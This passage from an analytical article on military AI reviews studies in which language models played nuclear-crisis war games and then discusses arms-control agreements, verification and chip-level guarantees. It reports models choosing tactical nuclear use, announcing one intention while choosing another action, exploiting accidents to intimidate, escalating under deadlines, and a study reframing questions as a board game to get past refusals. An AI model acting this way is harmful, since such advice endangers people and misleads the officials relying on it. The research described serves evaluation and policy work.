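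The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its choices.

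The organisers told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well the crew had trained. Neither factor measurably changed what the experts recommended. This weakens the hope that users will hold back an unreliable weapon out of self-interest.

A later study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer models with university students in four training games, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The second-round range is about what random choice would produce, since players had three to six options for each decision. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, although the models explained theirs mostly in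 terms of stability and cooperation.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In one of these experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

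At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18 per cent of those that went as far as tactical nuclear use.

The finding most relevant to time pressure is that GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every match against the other two models. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. It had no less time to think, but it knew that defeat would be final after a certain turn. A government would be in a similar position if it expected AI to give a rival a permanent advantage by some date.

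Payne also built accidents into the games. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Several times a model planned to exploit the fear its own accident had caused instead of reassuring the other side. Real governments can telephone each other after an accident, provided they have a channel for it and the other side answers.

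Simulated all-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. One of those actions was a set of limited strikes that GPT-5.2 had described as "controlled".

The rules help explain why the games were so violent. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and could win by gaining enough of it, so concessions could hardly help a player. No population or parliament punished a leader who used nuclear weapons. Payne had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

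### What such games predict

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict Payne. CSIS and Scale AI, which supplies the Pentagon, jointly collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

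The two results are closer than they look, because a small risk on each decision becomes a large one over a long crisis. An average game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's scoring and from how each side reacted to the other.

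Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer who asks only once has no way of knowing how different the next answer would have been. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), which may partly reflect how these countries really behave.

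The language a model works in can change whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that had the only nuclear weapons and was already winning. The rules made a launch a certain win with no retaliation, and Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the question stayed in English in a follow-up test, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

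These games are therefore poor forecasts of what a government using AI would do, because they leave out the ministers, allies and voters who restrain real leaders, and because companies have since replaced most of the models. They are still good evidence of how unreliable the advice could be. A model that seems cautious in a test may stop being cautious if the crisis has a deadline or the staff phrase the question differently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a better use for models, generating many plausible paths to escalation that planners may have missed, where varied answers are an advantage.

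### Whether machines could calm a crisis

AI might also make accidental war less likely. Many crises have been dangerous because leaders knew too little, and software that sorts satellite images faster could show that a rival's tanks had stayed in their barracks. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second AI system could have helped by comparing the report with the original manifest before anyone sent it out.

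Faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a leader has 25 minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and analysts need 12 minutes to confirm it. If software does the same work in two minutes, the leader has 23 minutes to think instead of 13. But the armed forces may use the time saved to demand an earlier decision.

Machines don't get tired, lose their tempers or feel humiliated. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed something like patience. When it played against itself, the crisis lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. But other models exploited its restraint, so a patient machine calms a crisis only if its opponent is patient too. Payne also suggests that models may lack the dread that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Lamparth and colleagues recall that in earlier American war games, replacing people with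 computer models that weren't language models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

The calming effect is therefore most plausible where AI checks facts and people choose the response, and least plausible where AI recommends one.

### Nuclear warning and command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise covers only the final decision, which AI could still influence by interpreting radar and satellite signals, estimating what the enemy intends and drafting the options a president sees.

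An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Once officers have confirmed the warning, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. China has traditionally planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, which allows more time. In December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon repeated its claim that China was making progress towards launching on warning, and reported that China had fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in a 2024 test. A Chinese policy paper fell short of confirming the Pentagon's account. If the Pentagon is right, China will join the United States and Russia in depending on warning systems to be correct within minutes.

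Missile-warning systems have been wrong before. On 26 September 1983, less than a month after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

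Better software would have helped Petrov, but perhaps not enough. Suppose that a real attack occurs in one serious crisis in 1,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of crises with no attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 50 per cent, giving leaders more reason to believe an alarm that would still be wrong about half the time.

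Nobody can measure these rates properly, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to provide data. Developers have to train the software on simulations, and it may fail when it encounters something the simulations left out, such as the clouds that triggered the 1983 false alarm. A language model might be able to reproduce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, but the experiments give little assurance that it would apply the argument every time.

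Giving machines more control might also help to deter an attack, as in Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban blockade. Payne cites experiments in which Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats may be more credible when automation reduces human control. TechSpot reports that James Johnson, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear strategy, also thinks AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats seem more credible.

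In the 1980s, the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter. If leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker, who would still have to take the last step. A fully automatic version would deter an enemy only as long as it never mistook an earthquake, a communications failure or a cyberattack for a war.

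## What the rivals have agreed, and what could be checked

States that distrust each other can still agree to limit their weapons, because one side's loss in war does not always equal the other's gain, and some bargains benefit both. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping any war small, and spending less on preparing for one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American government laboratory, make the same point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

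Suppose two navies decide each year whether their drone boats may open fire without asking a person. If both hold back, accidents are rare and each gains 3 points. If both let the boats decide, each gains 1. If only one lets them decide, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each navy does better by letting the boats decide, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

An agreement can change this if it lasts for years and ends when one side catches the other cheating. Over ten years, a navy gains 30 if both sides keep the agreement. A navy that cheats gains 4 a year until its rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards, so if it hides the breach for *T* years it gains 10 + 3*T*. That is more than 30 only if *T* is above about 6.7, so inspectors have more than six years to find a breach before cheating gains more than keeping the agreement.

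### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by studying its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

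Software is also easy to copy and change. When the two sides destroyed their banned missiles, inspectors could count the wreckage. But a government that deletes a program in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, and it can load a different program an hour after they leave.

Military and civilian AI are hard to separate. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023 that governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies develop the leading AI models. An inspector looking for a targeting model might have to search the servers of a firm that also serves hospitals and banks. Kissinger and Allison also warned that the technology could advance while diplomats were still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for formal limits, and point to confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals share information without limiting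 weapons.

### What exists so far

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What it covers | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | The United States, Britain, Canada, all EU states, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and others | Lawful use, and systems that a country's own defence staff can audit | Voluntary |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise by two leaders, one now out of office |
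| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits, and a way to make contact after an incident | A commitment to talk, with no limits |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | The United States and China | Human control of AI, which each side describes differently | Spoken |
| UN weapons-convention mandate, November 2026 | 128 states, including all three rivals | Two years of work on lethal autonomous weapons | Any state can block binding rules |

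None of these provides for inspections by a rival. The Biden–Xi statement concerned only nuclear use, though Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement on autonomous weapons. They also report that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI accepted its declaration, but neither the United States nor China signed it. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired the same month.

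#### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington in September. Their governments announced both in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

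Neither government has published the channel's format, the institutions that will run it or the procedures for responding, according to Fakti's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026). A naval commander might be able to use it at any hour, or it might only connect two ministries during office hours. A good channel could have let American officials ask about the Chinese ship they nearly boarded in the spring, but only if Chinese officials had answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

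The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said they agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation.

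Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included Bessent's agreement, Voice of America reported, so Beijing could deny it without breaking its word.

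#### The UN conference in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus. Under the CCW (2025) mandate, a group of government experts was to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a United Nations (2026) transcript shows.

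In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China and eight other states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A French researcher quoted in the article described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

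When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. It had raised the same objection two years earlier (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Russia has long held that the existing laws of war are enough.

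*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Friday its supporters were offering a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

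Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The United States was therefore resisting a legal rule in Geneva in the same week that Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement.

The new mandate is still a small advance on the old one because it asks the experts to write an instrument instead of elements of one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI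 risks, complained that states had agreed to a fourteenth year of talks.

Governments that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither of those treaties.

### Rules of conduct

Rules of conduct restrict how armed forces behave without limiting which weapons they have. The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. An agreement on unmanned vessels could require them to keep a minimum distance from a rival's ships and forbid them to aim weapons at those ships.

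Such a rule is easy to check because each navy's own radar and cameras record how the other's boats move. A state could break it and blame a software fault, which its rival might be unable to disprove. The violation would intimidate the rival somewhat, but the state would risk losing a boat or starting a fight.

It is much harder to check whether a person approved an attack, because the explosion looks the same either way. A government could let inspectors read its approval records, but an officer who approves 100 targets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, so the records could be genuine even if the officer barely considered the targets. A state would gain almost nothing by leaving the officer out in peacetime, but in the first hours of a war doing so might save the minutes that decide who fires first. By then the state may no longer care about the agreement.

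The promise about nuclear weapons is slightly different, because a government that automated retaliation to frighten an enemy would have to tell the enemy, and so admit that it had broken the promise. If it only wanted to launch faster, it could keep the change secret. To find out, inspectors would need access to its command system, which no nuclear power is likely to grant.

### Limits on particular weapons or uses

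The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed or used to attack people, and to restrict the others.

An inspector can measure a drone's range and warhead and count how many a state owns. Sometimes the hardware also shows how the drone is controlled. Russia's Molniya drones, for example, lacked a control antenna, so no pilot could have been steering them. Finding an antenna is much weaker evidence of human control, because a drone that has one may still choose its own target when the link fails. The Molniya's software was unencrypted, but inspectors may be unable to read software that its maker has encrypted. Wreckage may be the best evidence inspectors ever get, and they can examine it only after the weapon has been used.

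A state could cheaply evade a ban on drone modules that choose their own targets. At the prices Ukraine pays for terminal-guidance modules, it could stockpile 100,000 of them for $10 million or less. Few people want to ban those, but a module that also chose targets would probably look much the same and need not cost much more. A state with a hidden stock could fit the modules to its drones at the start of a war, while jammers could still stop the enemy's drones. Its advantage would last until the enemy brought out its own hidden stock or copied the modules. Copying took months rather than years for most innovations in Ukraine.

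A cap on all attack drones would avoid the software problem, since inspectors could just count the drones. However, Taiwan and Ukraine depend on such drones to offset larger neighbours, and China's factories could replace a destroyed stock fastest. Large systems, such as unmanned warships and drones that fly beside fighter jets, are better candidates for a cap because they need ports or airbases and a state can't hide many of them.

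In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had come to rely on them. The United States, China and Russia all later accepted the ban. They gave up little, because lasers that guide bombs or measure distance remained legal. Autonomous drones are already so useful that limits on them would be harder to agree on.

### Limits on compute

Several proposals that Hatz reviewed treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. A state could agree to limit the amount of computing it uses to train any one model, or the number of chips it owns.

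Computing hardware is much easier to inspect than software. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors on site could check serial numbers against sales records, but they couldn't tell from the building what the chips were calculating. A government could hide a forbidden training run among permitted ones, rent chips in another country, spread the work over several small sites or find a method that needs less computing. It could also steal a finished model.

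The gain might be a model that finds software flaws its rivals have missed, with a lead of some months, or much longer if Amodei is right about powerful AI. A compute limit would not restrict most drones, because their recognition software runs on small onboard computers.

China would probably object that a cap on new chips would preserve the American advantage. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviews. According to the same study, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. Export controls designed to keep China behind make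 it harder for Washington to present a cap as fair.

#### Hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would use hardware attached to AI chips to check compliance. Manufacturers would seal each chip in a protective case with a second, smaller processor that monitored its work. This processor would issue statements that outsiders could verify, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, and could also block forbidden jobs. Opening the case would disable the device. An inspector could then check a rival's compliance without seeing its models or data.

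In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rivals could come to trust such a device. China would worry about an American design, with some reason, since people have long suspected the NSA of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards. The two countries could design the device together and justify each choice to the other. They could also use two processors, one from each side, and have the device lock unless their outputs matched. Or each side could build the protective case for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not have one side build the other's processor, because a hidden flaw there could let one country restrict the other's AI.

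Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing staff from each bloc on site, assigning chips to testing centres at random and examining perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If someone secretly adds *n* altered devices to production and inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

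| Altered devices | Examining 1 in 1,000 | Examining 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | more than 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they do, sampling works well against a state that wants to train a large forbidden model, because that takes thousands of chips. It hardly works against the theft of a powerful model, because one altered device may be enough to extract it, and the thief can then run copies on chips outside the system.

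Physical protection is the least developed part. Engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically, but they have no equally good way to prove that nobody can open a case unnoticed, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial seals would withstand a determined government. The scheme would also require registering the chips already sold without the device and finding any that a state has hidden. A country with its own factories could make unprotected chips in secret. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such factories, and assume that the threat of retaliation would deter most cheating once the agencies could detect it.

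### Whether limits bind only the law-abiding

Critics of arms control object that agreements disarm honest states while dishonest ones cheat. Their best example is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. AI has the same two problems. In 2025, five NATO members that border Russia began leaving the mine-ban treaty because Russia had never joined and they wanted mines to defend themselves.

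Cold War rivals also kept arms agreements out of self-interest. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles, which suited both sides because new defences on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take it down. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

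The drone-boat example shows how much trust an agreement needs. Without one, each navy gains 10 over ten years. If a navy signs and its rival cheats unnoticed for two years, it gets nothing for those two years and 1 a year for the other eight, a total of 8. It risks losing 2 for the chance of gaining an extra 20, so it should sign if it thinks the rival is more than 9 per cent likely to comply. If instead it loses 20 a year while deceived, because the rival's secret weapon is far more dangerous, its total falls to −32, and it should sign only if it thinks compliance is more than 68 per cent likely.

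The lower figure probably applies to unmanned boats, since a navy that discovers it has been deceived can change its own boats' orders within days. Governments that expect powerful AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would need far more assurance than satellites and chip counts can provide.
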